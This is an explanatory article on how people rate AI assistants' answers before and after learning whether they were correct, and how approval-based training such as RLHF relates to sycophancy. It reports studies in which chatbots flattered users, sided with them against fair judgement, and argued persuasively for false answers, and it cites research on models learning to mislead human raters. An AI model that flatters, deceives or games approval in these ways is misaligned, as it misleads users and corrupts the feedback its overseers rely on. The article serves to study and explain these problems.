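# Re-rating AI answers after the correct answer or outcome is revealed

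## What does it mean to re-rate an AI answer after the truth is known?

Re-rating an AI answer means scoring it once after reading it and again after learning whether it was correct or how acting on it turned out. Researchers use this procedure with AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to study how much people's approval of an answer depends on not yet knowing whether it is true. The scores are also useful in practice because developers train assistants partly on what people say they like.

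Outside a study, an answer usually gets one score at most. People who ask about a drug dose or a tax rule can rarely judge the reply when they get it, because they don't already know the answer, and they may never find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that in many domains people may not get timely feedback on whether the assistant was right.

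### The tenant's deposit

Suppose a tenant in California has moved out of her apartment and asks an AI assistant how long her landlord legally has to return her deposit. The assistant immediately gives a clear answer that the landlord has 60 days and that there is no point in complaining before then. She scores the answer 6 out of 7. A week later, she reads in California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* that a landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return either the full deposit or the remainder with an itemised list of deductions. A researcher asks her to score the assistant's answer again, and she gives it a 2.

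The 6 is her immediate rating, the score a user gives an answer before learning whether it was correct or what came of it. The reveal is the step at which she learns the correct answer or the outcome; here it is the line about 21 days. The 2 is her hindsight rating, the score the same user gives the same answer after the reveal. The rating shift is the hindsight rating minus the immediate rating:

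rating shift = 2 − 6 = −4

A negative shift means that the score fell. If the assistant had said 21 days and the tenant had only half believed it, she might have raised her score from 5 to 7, a shift of +2. A shift of zero is harder to interpret. She may have suspected the truth all along, or she may have been scoring something the reveal does not affect, such as how politely the assistant wrote. The scale also limits the shift. A score of 6 out of 7 can rise by only one point but fall by five, so when most people start high, falls will tend to look larger than rises regardless of how their opinions change.

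### Learning the truth and learning the outcome

In a correctness reveal, people learn whether an answer was true. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a phone chat. In it, a chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. Everyone had to look at the chat for at least 30 seconds and then answer questions about it. The next screen showed the correct response and whether the chatbot had got it right. People then rated the chatbot again, without having acted on its answer.

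A consequence reveal shows the rater what happened, in reality or in simulation, after the user acted on the answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set up a mock shop for this purpose in *RLHS*. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to question a chatbot about products whose features were hidden. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction. Buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants gave a second rating, which Liang and colleagues call the "hindsight" rating.

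In that shop, buyers usually learn whether the answer was true at the same time as they learn how the purchase turned out. If the chatbot said a television had 8K and the buyer then finds that it doesn't, the buyer learns both that the claim was false and that the purchase went badly. But a true answer can also end badly. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the tenant that the landlord has 21 days to return her money. She counts on having it by then and promises it as a down payment on a new apartment, but the landlord ignores the law and she loses the apartment. A false answer can likewise end well. Suppose the assistant wrongly says 14 days. She sends a stern letter on day 15, and the landlord, who doesn't know the rule either, pays the next morning.

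Truth also differs from soundness. An answer is sound if it was well supported by what anyone could have known at the time, even if it proved wrong. The distinction hardly matters for a legal deadline, because the rule was in a public guide on the day she asked. It matters much more for questions about the future, such as whether a landlord will give in after one letter, because an assistant can weigh the evidence properly and still be wrong.

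### Comparing each person with himself or herself

Re-rating is a within-subject design, in which researchers subtract each person's first score from that same person's second score. They do this because people use scales differently. Suppose the tenant goes from 6 to 2, and a sterner neighbour, reading the same answer and the same correction, goes from 4 to 1. Their shifts, −4 and −3, are fairly close. If the researchers had taken only a "before" score from the tenant and only an "after" score from the neighbour, the difference would be −5. With the roles swapped, it would be −2. Most of the gap between −5 and −2 comes from the neighbour's general severity, and subtracting each person's own first score removes much of it. A between-subjects design, in which one group scores the answer without knowing the truth and a separate group scores it knowing the truth, needs many people to average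 out such differences.

When people rate the same answer twice, their memory of the first rating can affect the second. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had each student judge both members of matched pairs of medical decisions that differed only in their outcomes. They noted that this design makes small effects easier to distinguish from random noise but also shrinks them, because people remember their earlier answers. Many of their students reported repeating one. When *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, it no longer had each person judge both versions. In a re-rating study, people may have given their first score only a minute earlier, so the tendency to repeat it could be strong. They may also be inclined to change it, since someone who hears the same question again straight after a dramatic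 correction can easily guess that the researchers expect a different reply.

A study can also combine the two designs. Warren and colleagues assigned some people to correct answers and others to incorrect ones, and had each person rate their trust before and after the reveal.

### What the score is a score of

The instruction "Rate this answer from 1 to 7" doesn't specify what the rating should measure. It could measure at least four things, and researchers have asked about each of them.

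- Satisfaction: how pleased the user is with the help. Liang and colleagues asked for this, on a scale from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).
- Perceived accuracy: how true the user takes the answer to be. Warren and colleagues asked how accurate or inaccurate people thought the response was. They put the question only before the reveal, which makes sense, since afterwards it would mostly test whether people had read the previous screen.
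- The quality of the answer given what could be known: whether it was a sound answer. Baron and Hershey asked for something close to this when they reminded students to judge a decision by "the quality of thinking that went into it".
- Trust in the system: how far the user would rely on its other answers. "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?" was Warren and colleagues' wording. Here the score attaches to the assistant, and the answer serves as evidence about it.

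These four can move in different directions after the same reveal. The table shows what one might reasonably expect of the tenant in each version of her story, once she knows both the rule and the outcome.

| What happened | Satisfaction | Perceived accuracy | Quality given what could be known | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant said 60 days; the rule is 21; she waited for nothing | falls | falls | falls | falls |
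| Assistant said 21 days, correctly; the landlord ignored the law and she lost the new apartment | may well fall | holds or rises | holds | holds or rises |
| Assistant said 14 days, wrongly; the landlord paid at once | may well rise | falls | falls | falls |

All four columns agree only in the 60-day story. In the other two stories, a tenant given a single unlabelled scale has to decide what to rate, so two tenants with identical opinions could give opposite scores. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies have the same problem.

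### Why developers collect ratings on the spot

Much of the interest in the first score comes from its use in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to produce answers that people rate highly. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, usually choices between two answers rather than numerical ratings, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use the reward model to score many of the language model's answers and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also uses machine-generated data and problems with checkable solutions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*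 that human feedback still has a central role in this process, and that most of the preference data record what people want in the short term.

Developers have good reasons to collect immediate ratings. The user is still at the screen, rating takes one tap, and the ratings cover qualities such as tone and helpfulness, for which no answer key exists. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says thumbs data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also uses the data to compare a new version of ChatGPT with the old one on a small group of users before release. A hindsight rating is much harder to collect. The developer would have to wait until the deposit arrived or failed to arrive, find the tenant again, and hope she remembered the answer. So RLHF relies mostly on immediate assessments, as Liang and colleagues observe, and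 later verdicts mostly go unrecorded. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found a few such verdicts in conversations with Claude, where people had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. The method could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

One known hazard of training on approval is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If the tenant had written "he's got two months, hasn't he?" and the assistant had replied that she was quite right, that would be a small case of it. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) linked sycophancy to the ratings themselves, finding that people in existing preference data were more likely to prefer a response that matched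 the user's views. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it within days. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, among several other changes, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination had made ChatGPT more sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

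### Two readings of a fall from 6 to 2

One reading of the tenant's −4 is that her first rating was uninformed. She could not check the deadline, so she rated what she could see, a prompt and confident reply. Had she known the rule, she would have given a 2 at the start. On this reading, the shift is justified updating, a change of rating that the new facts warrant, given what the rater was asked. If so, a developer who trained on her original 6 would have rewarded the assistant for sounding right.

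The other reading is that knowing the outcome biases the second rating. Psychologists distinguish two ways this can happen. Hindsight bias is overestimating, once the outcome is known, how predictable it was. Baron and Hershey credit Baruch Fischhoff with demonstrating it. In his 1975 study, subjects who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who did not know. The tenant shows hindsight bias if she now feels that anyone could have seen 60 days was too long. Outcome bias is giving the outcome more weight in judging a decision or answer than it deserves as evidence of quality. It can occur even when the judge knows the true odds and does not misjudge how predictable the result was. Experiments have repeatedly found it in judgments of human decisions. The tenant shows outcome bias if she marks down the correct 21-day answer because she lost the new apartment.

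In the original deposit story, the much more plausible criticism is that her 6 was uninformed, because the answer was false on the day she received it and a public web page would have shown that. In a different case, the landlord has kept $900 for cleaning, and she asks whether to take him to small claims court. The assistant correctly explains that a landlord may charge only for making the place as clean as it was when she moved in. It says that her photographs give her a good chance but warns that she could still lose. She scores this answer 6, sues, loses, and rescores it 2. The loss might be a sign that the assistant misjudged her odds, though a single case is weak evidence of that. If her odds were good, losing did not make the answer any less sound, and a score meant to measure soundness should have stayed near 6. Her rating shift is −4 in both cases, even though the assistant got the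 law wrong only in the first.

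## Why do people approve of wrong or flattering answers before they know?

The tenant who gave the false 60-day answer 6 out of 7 didn't know the rule, so she had to go by how the answer read or how well it fitted what she already believed.

An answer is fluent if it is coherent and easy to read. When a person writes fluently about a subject, that is some evidence that they know it, since someone who has never looked at tenancy law will usually struggle to write three smooth paragraphs about it. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so their fluency is much weaker evidence. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who mainly used a chatbot felt more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them thought the chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

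A confident tone can mislead in a similar way. A friend who says "60 days, definitely" has a reason to be careful because she will be embarrassed if she is wrong, but an assistant can say the same thing without that risk. People can also mistake length for thoroughness. Agreement is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If the tenant already half believed that the landlord had two months, "60 days" matches her belief, which is all she can check it against.

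### Wrong answers that people cannot check

Jones and colleagues tested how well people can tell a good adviser from a bad one. They wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Students in a preliminary study got 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

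In each of four experiments, people answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a chatbot told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's original answer, and Jones and colleagues counted how many people it persuaded.

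People in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, and people in Experiment 2 did not. These two experiments took place at different times, so Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 students who were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. It left out the adviser that was right half the time. Experiment 4 compared chatbots with human advisers. Everyone in it got feedback, and no adviser was wrong every time. The table shows the percentage of people who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, by the adviser's record in the first four.

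| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback on correctness | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People relied much more on the adviser that had been right when they got feedback. Without feedback, they relied on both about equally, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

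The percentages depend heavily on which question came last. In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the person had felt unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. In Experiment 3, they chose the question each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had the chatbot adviser argue for the wrong answer. Only about 3% would have switched by chance, but nearly half the people without feedback did, even though the chatbot had just argued for four other wrong answers.

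It is also worrying that 67% of the people who had learned from feedback that their adviser was reliable followed it the first time it was wrong.

All of these figures measure whether people adopted the adviser's answer, not how they rated it. The tenant might act on an answer she would score 3 if she had nothing better, or give a courteous answer a 6 and then ignore it. In a survey at the end, people scored from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the adviser in a real situation, which is the closest measure to a rating. Students in Experiment 1, who had seen the correct answers, gave the always-wrong adviser 2.5 and the always-right one 4.1. Students in Experiment 2, who had not seen them, gave 3.9 and 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that people rate a bad adviser more harshly once they know the correct answers. But the two experiments used different students,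 and each student scored the adviser only once, so neither experiment measured how any one student's rating changed.

In the first conversation of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with people who got no feedback, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. By the last conversation, though, an adviser's record made no difference to how many people followed it. A likely reason is that people had felt sure of themselves on the early questions but not on the last one. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a person who was 90% confident was 17 percentage points more likely to be persuaded of a true answer than of a false one. For a person who was 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, so many immediate ratings probably come from people closer to 50% confidence.

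Conversation made the advice more persuasive. In Experiment 3, 42% of people who had a conversation with the adviser switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer. In a conversation, an adviser can give reasons, including invented ones. Chatbots arguing for a false answer made false statements in 94% of conversations.

Some errors are nearly impossible for a reader to catch. In the billiard-ball question, the model's arguments were otherwise correct but repeatedly gave Mount Everest's height on the shrunken Earth as about 0.15 mm instead of about 0.04 mm. Other falsehoods are hard to defend. A sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size on day 9, and chatbots instructed to argue for day 5 stopped defending that answer in 54% of conversations.

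The effect of length is less clear. The chatbots in Experiment 4 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and persuaded more people, but they also used far more mathematics. The number of messages in a conversation had little or no relation to whether the adviser succeeded.

Flattery was more clearly linked to agreement. When a chatbot flattered the person in its opening message, the odds that the person would end up agreeing were about two and a half times as high, even after Jones and colleagues allowed for how the person had begun the conversation. But the flattery wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about those conversations may explain the difference. Nor is flattery necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, was highly persuasive while flattering people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

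Jones and colleagues told their participants not to look anything up, but Yazan and colleagues let 199 people use any source they liked. Each person answered six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the chatbot's answers, chosen at random, were wrong. For example, when asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, some people saw the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw Asian elephants. People could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people got the answers in a neutral style, while others got the same answers in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!"

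People accepted wrong answers even though they could start checking with one click. Whether they checked depended more on their existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, than on the answer itself. Some checked every time and others never did. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it was warm. The warm and neutral versions gave the same answers, so this difference must come from their style.

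Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources are confusing or conflict, so the answers were unusually hard to check. Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, but consulting other AI tools was. Like Jones and colleagues, they measured whether people agreed with the chatbot and did not ask them to score each answer.

### Answers that agree with the user

Unlike a warm style, sycophancy changes the content of an answer to suit the user. Users find this hard to catch because they would check the answer against their own beliefs. A tenant who thinks the landlord has two months doesn't have to be vain to give a high score to an assistant that agrees, because the answer looks accurate to her.

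Sharma, Tong and colleagues linked sycophancy to human ratings in 2023. Wen and colleagues (2024) then reported, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making it better at the task.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied the effects of sycophancy during a longer task. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew some machine learning to repair two programs, one meant to predict who has a high income and the other to predict wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each. For one program, students could consult a chatbot told to go along with their ideas. For the other, they could consult a chatbot without such instructions, which tended to correct mistakes. Before and after 10 to 15 minutes with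 each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, a result statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Only the correcting chatbot significantly weakened students' mistaken beliefs. It did not significantly increase the number of statements they judged correctly, so students mainly improved in how much confidence they placed in true and false statements.

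Students also rated both chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and the ratings did not differ significantly. When Bo and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, 17 of the 24 (71%) had not noticed the sycophancy. Twelve of these had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and the other five mentioned differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the ratings, but the contrast between the similar ratings and the difference in performance is still striking.

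The students had some sense of how the work had gone. They gave the correcting chatbot higher scores for suggesting alternative ideas and thought their program had improved more with it. Some didn't blame the agreeable chatbot for the poor result, and one attributed it to having asked uninformed questions. Another student told the correcting chatbot that the program was not overfitting (fitting its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones). The chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low score for reliability, still believing it had been wrong.

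Unlike the faulty programs, personal conflicts often have no right answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants respond to such conflicts. Some of their material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In one case The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Across 2,000 posts where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, 11 AI models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

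Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments to see how people react to such replies. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined they had written a post and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of what the writer had done. The participants did not know how the strangers had voted. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove.

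People rated the approving replies higher in quality in all three experiments, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a 7-point scale. They also trusted the approving adviser more and were more willing to consult it again. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

Approval had a larger effect on how people saw themselves. People who got approving replies felt between one and two points more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who got disapproving replies, and they were less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. This complicates later ratings, because the reply may already have strengthened the belief that people judge it against.

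Ratings were also a poor guide to how much a reply influenced people. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People scored the supposedly human reply 0.64 points higher, but it changed their view of the dispute no more than the reply labeled as AI did. A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to the quality score. This suggests that the approval in a reply mattered more than its tone, which doesn't contradict Yazan and colleagues' findings because they measured agreement with factual answers.

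None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of the gap in quality scores comes from people rewarding flattery and how much, if any, comes from people marking down criticism. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

Scores like these do more harm once a developer trains on them. Bo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew. OpenAI said that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main training signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

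Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main training signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9. The honest reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but averaging the two signals puts the flattering reply ahead, 7.5 to 6.5.

The same kind of approval also affected the decision to release the update. According to OpenAI, the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it, and the company released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

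### What a study could reveal about flattery

When an assistant gets a legal deadline wrong, a study can reveal the correct number of days, but flattery may contain no false statement to correct. Suppose the tenant moved out without cleaning the kitchen, and her flatmate spent a Sunday scrubbing it. She asks the assistant whether she did anything wrong, and it replies that moving is exhausting and that she was right to look after herself. She gives the answer a 6, and there is no public guide that a study could use to correct it.

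Cheng and colleagues point out that this kind of sycophancy is hard to check against any outside truth. It can occur even when the assistant disagrees with what the user says. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", the assistant both contradicts and flatters the user.

The researchers could show her what uninvolved people think by giving her story to 100 strangers, telling her that, say, 80 of them sided with the flatmate, and asking her to rate the answer again. Strangers have no friendship to protect and nothing to gain from pleasing her. But they know only what she chose to tell them, and their verdict reflects their own customs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's voters may reflect one population's norms, although their results held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead.

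It is also unclear whether a human verdict is the right standard. In July 2026, Cheng and colleagues replied in *Science* to Meng, who had questioned their methods and interpretation. In the reply, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), they concede that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point" and explain that people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral opinion, among other roles. If the tenant wanted comfort after a hard week, she could reasonably leave her satisfaction at 6 after hearing from the strangers, even while admitting that the answer was poor advice.

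A study could also ask the assistant about the same dispute from the flatmate's side. Suppose it tells the flatmate that she has every right to be angry and that the tenant was selfish. When the tenant sees that answer, she learns that the assistant's approval depended on who was asking. She then has good reason to trust it less and to put little weight on its praise. She still won't know who was right, because one of the two answers may be correct.

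The researchers would have to give the assistant the same facts both times and change only who is asking. A real flatmate might mention that the tenant had promised to clean, and a good adviser should change its answer after hearing that.

The remaining option is to wait and see what happens. If the tenant takes the assistant's advice and doesn't apologise, the flatmate may stop speaking to her. This consequence reveal shows the tenant something she cares about, but it is also the hardest to interpret, because the flatmate might forgive bad behaviour or might have been about to end the friendship anyway. Cheng and colleagues partly measured consequences by having people write to the other person in the imagined dispute. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. No real friend received these letters,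 so nobody knows how the disputes would have ended.

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Bo and colleagues report asking people to rate a flattering answer again after such a reveal, though both had the information to do so. Cheng and colleagues knew how strangers had voted on the disputes that people imagined, and Bo and colleagues had a list of the errors they had planted. Liang and colleagues did collect second ratings in the mock shop, but the reveal there was whether a product had the feature the buyer needed. These studies leave unclear how far the tenant's 6 would fall if she heard from the strangers or saw what the assistant had told her flatmate.

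## How do ratings change when people learn whether the answer was correct?

Researchers often have no correct answer to compare with a flattering response, but they can mark a factual answer right or wrong and tell people the result. For a study of this kind, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 participants in June 2025 from an online panel run by the polling company YouGov. All used generative AI at least once a month.

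Each person saw one answer to a question about a snake plant, a pushed block or a blood-pressure drug, with both the question and whether the answer was right chosen at random. The wrong answers read as smoothly as the right ones. The wrong advice for the snake plant was to water it every day and keep it in direct sunlight. The plant needs indirect light or partial shade, and its soil should dry out between waterings. For a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, the wrong answer gave an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared instead of 2, because it multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing. The wrong answer about the drug, labetalol, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

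The researchers also wanted to know whether extra information on the screen would help people judge the answer. They showed each person one of six versions:

- the answer alone
- a label under the answer giving the chatbot's confidence as high or low
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing high confidence ("Plant experts agree on this approach") or low confidence

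The high-confidence and low-confidence labels gave no real indication of whether an answer was correct.

Each person rated trust and overall impression twice, so the shifts measure how each person's own ratings changed. But when Warren and colleagues test whether trust fell further for medicine than for gardening, they compare the shifts of different people.

### Scores before the reveal

People who read a wrong answer, such as that a plant should get water every day or that a patient should start on 500 mg, rated its accuracy almost as highly as people who read a right one. Wrong answers averaged 3.628 and right ones 3.776 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 meant "mostly accurate". People who read wrong answers also thought they had nearly as much information for judging them, with averages of 3.374 for wrong answers and 3.444 for right ones, again on a scale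 from 1 to 5.

The gap in trust before the reveal was even smaller, with a Cohen's d of 0.084. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw a right answer would have about a 52% chance of trusting the chatbot more than a randomly chosen person who saw a wrong one.

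People who saw a version labeled high-confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average, and people who saw a version labeled low-confidence rated it at 3.62. That difference of 0.15 is about the same as the difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers.

The differences among the six versions were small. Trust was highest with the plain confidence label and the source icons, and lowest with the percentages. This is a little surprising, because most of the eight people Warren and colleagues had interviewed beforehand preferred percentages and thought them more exact. People were warier of medical answers than of the others, whatever else was on the screen.

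### Scores after the reveal

After seeing the correct response, people in the survey gave their "final impression" of the chatbot, "knowing that the response was correct" or "incorrect". The table shows the average scores and shifts. The two shifts are based on the roughly 4,100 people who had seen some indication of confidence.

| Question | When people answered | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
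| How accurate is the response? | Before | 3.776 | 3.628 |
| Is there enough information to judge it? | Before | 3.444 | 3.374 |
| How much would you trust the chatbot's responses? | Before and after | shift of +0.454 | shift of −1.419 |
| What is your overall impression of the chatbot? | Before and after | shift of +0.427 | shift of −1.848 |
| How likely are you to use it? | After | 3.58 | 1.755 |
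| How likely are you to recommend it? | After | 3.32 | 1.60 |

Warren and colleagues show average trust only in a chart, without figures in the text, but the minimum starting averages can be calculated from the shifts. The lowest possible score was 1, so people whose trust fell by 1.419 on average must have started at an average of at least 2.42. The same reasoning gives a starting average of at least 2.85 for overall impression. These people were not already hostile to the chatbot when they learned of its error.

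After the reveal, the effect size for trust was d = 1.935. On the same bell-curve assumption, there is about a 91% chance that a randomly chosen person who had seen a right answer would trust the chatbot more than one who had seen a wrong answer. The announcement must have caused nearly all of this gap, since the answers had made so little difference to trust a minute earlier.

Trust fell about three times as much after a wrong answer as it rose after a right one. Most people already thought the answer was at least partly accurate, so learning that it was correct gave them less new information than learning that it was incorrect. Whether the difference is the right size depends on how sure they were beforehand. The wording of the second question probably contributed too, because it reminded people of the verdict just as they chose a score. It is hard to say how much without a group that rated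 the chatbot twice and got no reveal.

People already knew before the reveal that chatbots make mistakes. In a separate survey of 1,000 regular users, Warren and colleagues found that 81% remembered getting false or inaccurate answers in the previous month. But people in the experiment knew this particular chatbot only from one answer. Once they learned that the answer was wrong, they had only a failure to judge it by, so their average score of 1.755 for willingness to use it is less harsh than it sounds.

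People can respond differently after seeing more outcomes. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) describes a study in which people made a series of predictions with advice from an AI system that was, on average, more accurate than they were. Feedback on the outcomes tended to make people rely on the system more as the study went on, although they relied on it less after a bad experience.

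Warren and colleagues did not find that dangerous errors reduced trust in a chatbot more than harmless ones. Across right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by an average of 0.563 for gardening, 0.462 for mathematics and 0.44 for medicine, and the differences between topics were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People had trusted the medical answers less to begin with, so they had less trust to lose. They also did not have to act on any of the answers.

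### Confident mistakes

In the interviews, people said they would react badly if an AI gave a wrong answer confidently. One 17-year-old said of a wrong answer labelled high confidence, "I'll be very mad", and added that he would probably give up using AI. Another interviewee thought a low-confidence label would at least have warned him.

The experiment found a small difference in this direction (d = 0.11). Trust fell by an average of 0.566 among people who had seen high confidence and 0.412 among those who had seen low confidence. Both averages combine people who learned that the answer was right with people who learned that it was wrong.

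Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks an expectation set by the label, and they think cautious labels may be safer. They point out that trust fell more when a high-confidence answer proved wrong than when a low-confidence answer proved right. But that comparison changes both the label and the correctness of the answer, and trust would fall more after a wrong answer even without labels. The useful comparison is between wrong answers labeled high-confidence and those labeled low-confidence. The label's effect did depend on whether the answer was right, but this accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in how trust shifted.

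Another possible explanation is that high-confidence labels made the answer look better at first, so the ratings of people who saw them started higher and had more room to drop. Suppose one person first gives the chatbot a 3, and another gives it a 4 only because of the label. If both give it a 2 after learning that it was wrong, their ratings fall by 1 and 2 points, though they now hold the same opinion. The results fit this explanation quite well. High confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, and the extra fall in trust was also 0.15 points, although accuracy and trust are different questions.

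After the reveal, trust and overall impression no longer differed significantly across the six versions people had seen. This makes sense if people had used the extra information to help judge whether the answer was right, since they no longer needed it. The result doesn't fully settle the question about confident mistakes, because the test compared kinds of indicator, such as percentages and source icons, rather than high and low confidence.

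Interviewees also disagreed about what the confidence labels meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. She would have good reason to feel misled by a confident error, while someone who reads "85%" as the chance of being right already expects a 15% chance of error.

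Confident errors seem to matter more when people see a series of them. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports a study of how people adjust to an AI system's confidence as they find out which of its answers are right. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to people's behaviour to estimate a learning rate, which measures how strongly a single result changes a person's trust. When the system was overconfident, the learning rate for people's general level of trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one.

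The loss of trust can also last. In experiments from *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people placed bets as they worked through a long series of an AI system's answers. Groups that saw three or more confidently wrong answers near the start bet between 5.3 and 5.9 on average after the fortieth question, compared with 6.8 for the group that saw none. Confident wrong answers reduced trust more than hesitant right ones did, but this comparison, too, changes both confidence and correctness.

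### Students who caught ChatGPT out

In *Believe in Artificial Intelligence?*, Amaro, Barra and colleagues studied what happened when students using ChatGPT saw it make things up. They recruited 62 Italian university students between January and April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and gave them questions to ask it. ChatGPT answered some correctly, such as finding the missing number in the sequence 25, 32, ?, 46, 53. It got others wrong, including a puzzle about how many neon fish were in an aquarium and a question about a character in a Rossini opera. The students also received the correct answers, so they could see when ChatGPT was wrong.

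A control group of 21 students asked ChatGPT only questions that it answered correctly. Another 21 started with questions it got wrong and then asked ones it got right, and the remaining 20 did the reverse. At the end, all the students rated their trust from 1 to 7 and their satisfaction from 1 to 10.

| Group | Average trust (1–7) | Average satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 5.25 | 8.14 |
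| Errors late | 4.99 | 8.30 |
| Errors early | 4.20 | 6.81 |

Early errors did more harm than late ones, and students who saw the errors late were about as satisfied as those who saw none. Amaro and colleagues attribute this to the primacy effect, the tendency to best remember what comes first.

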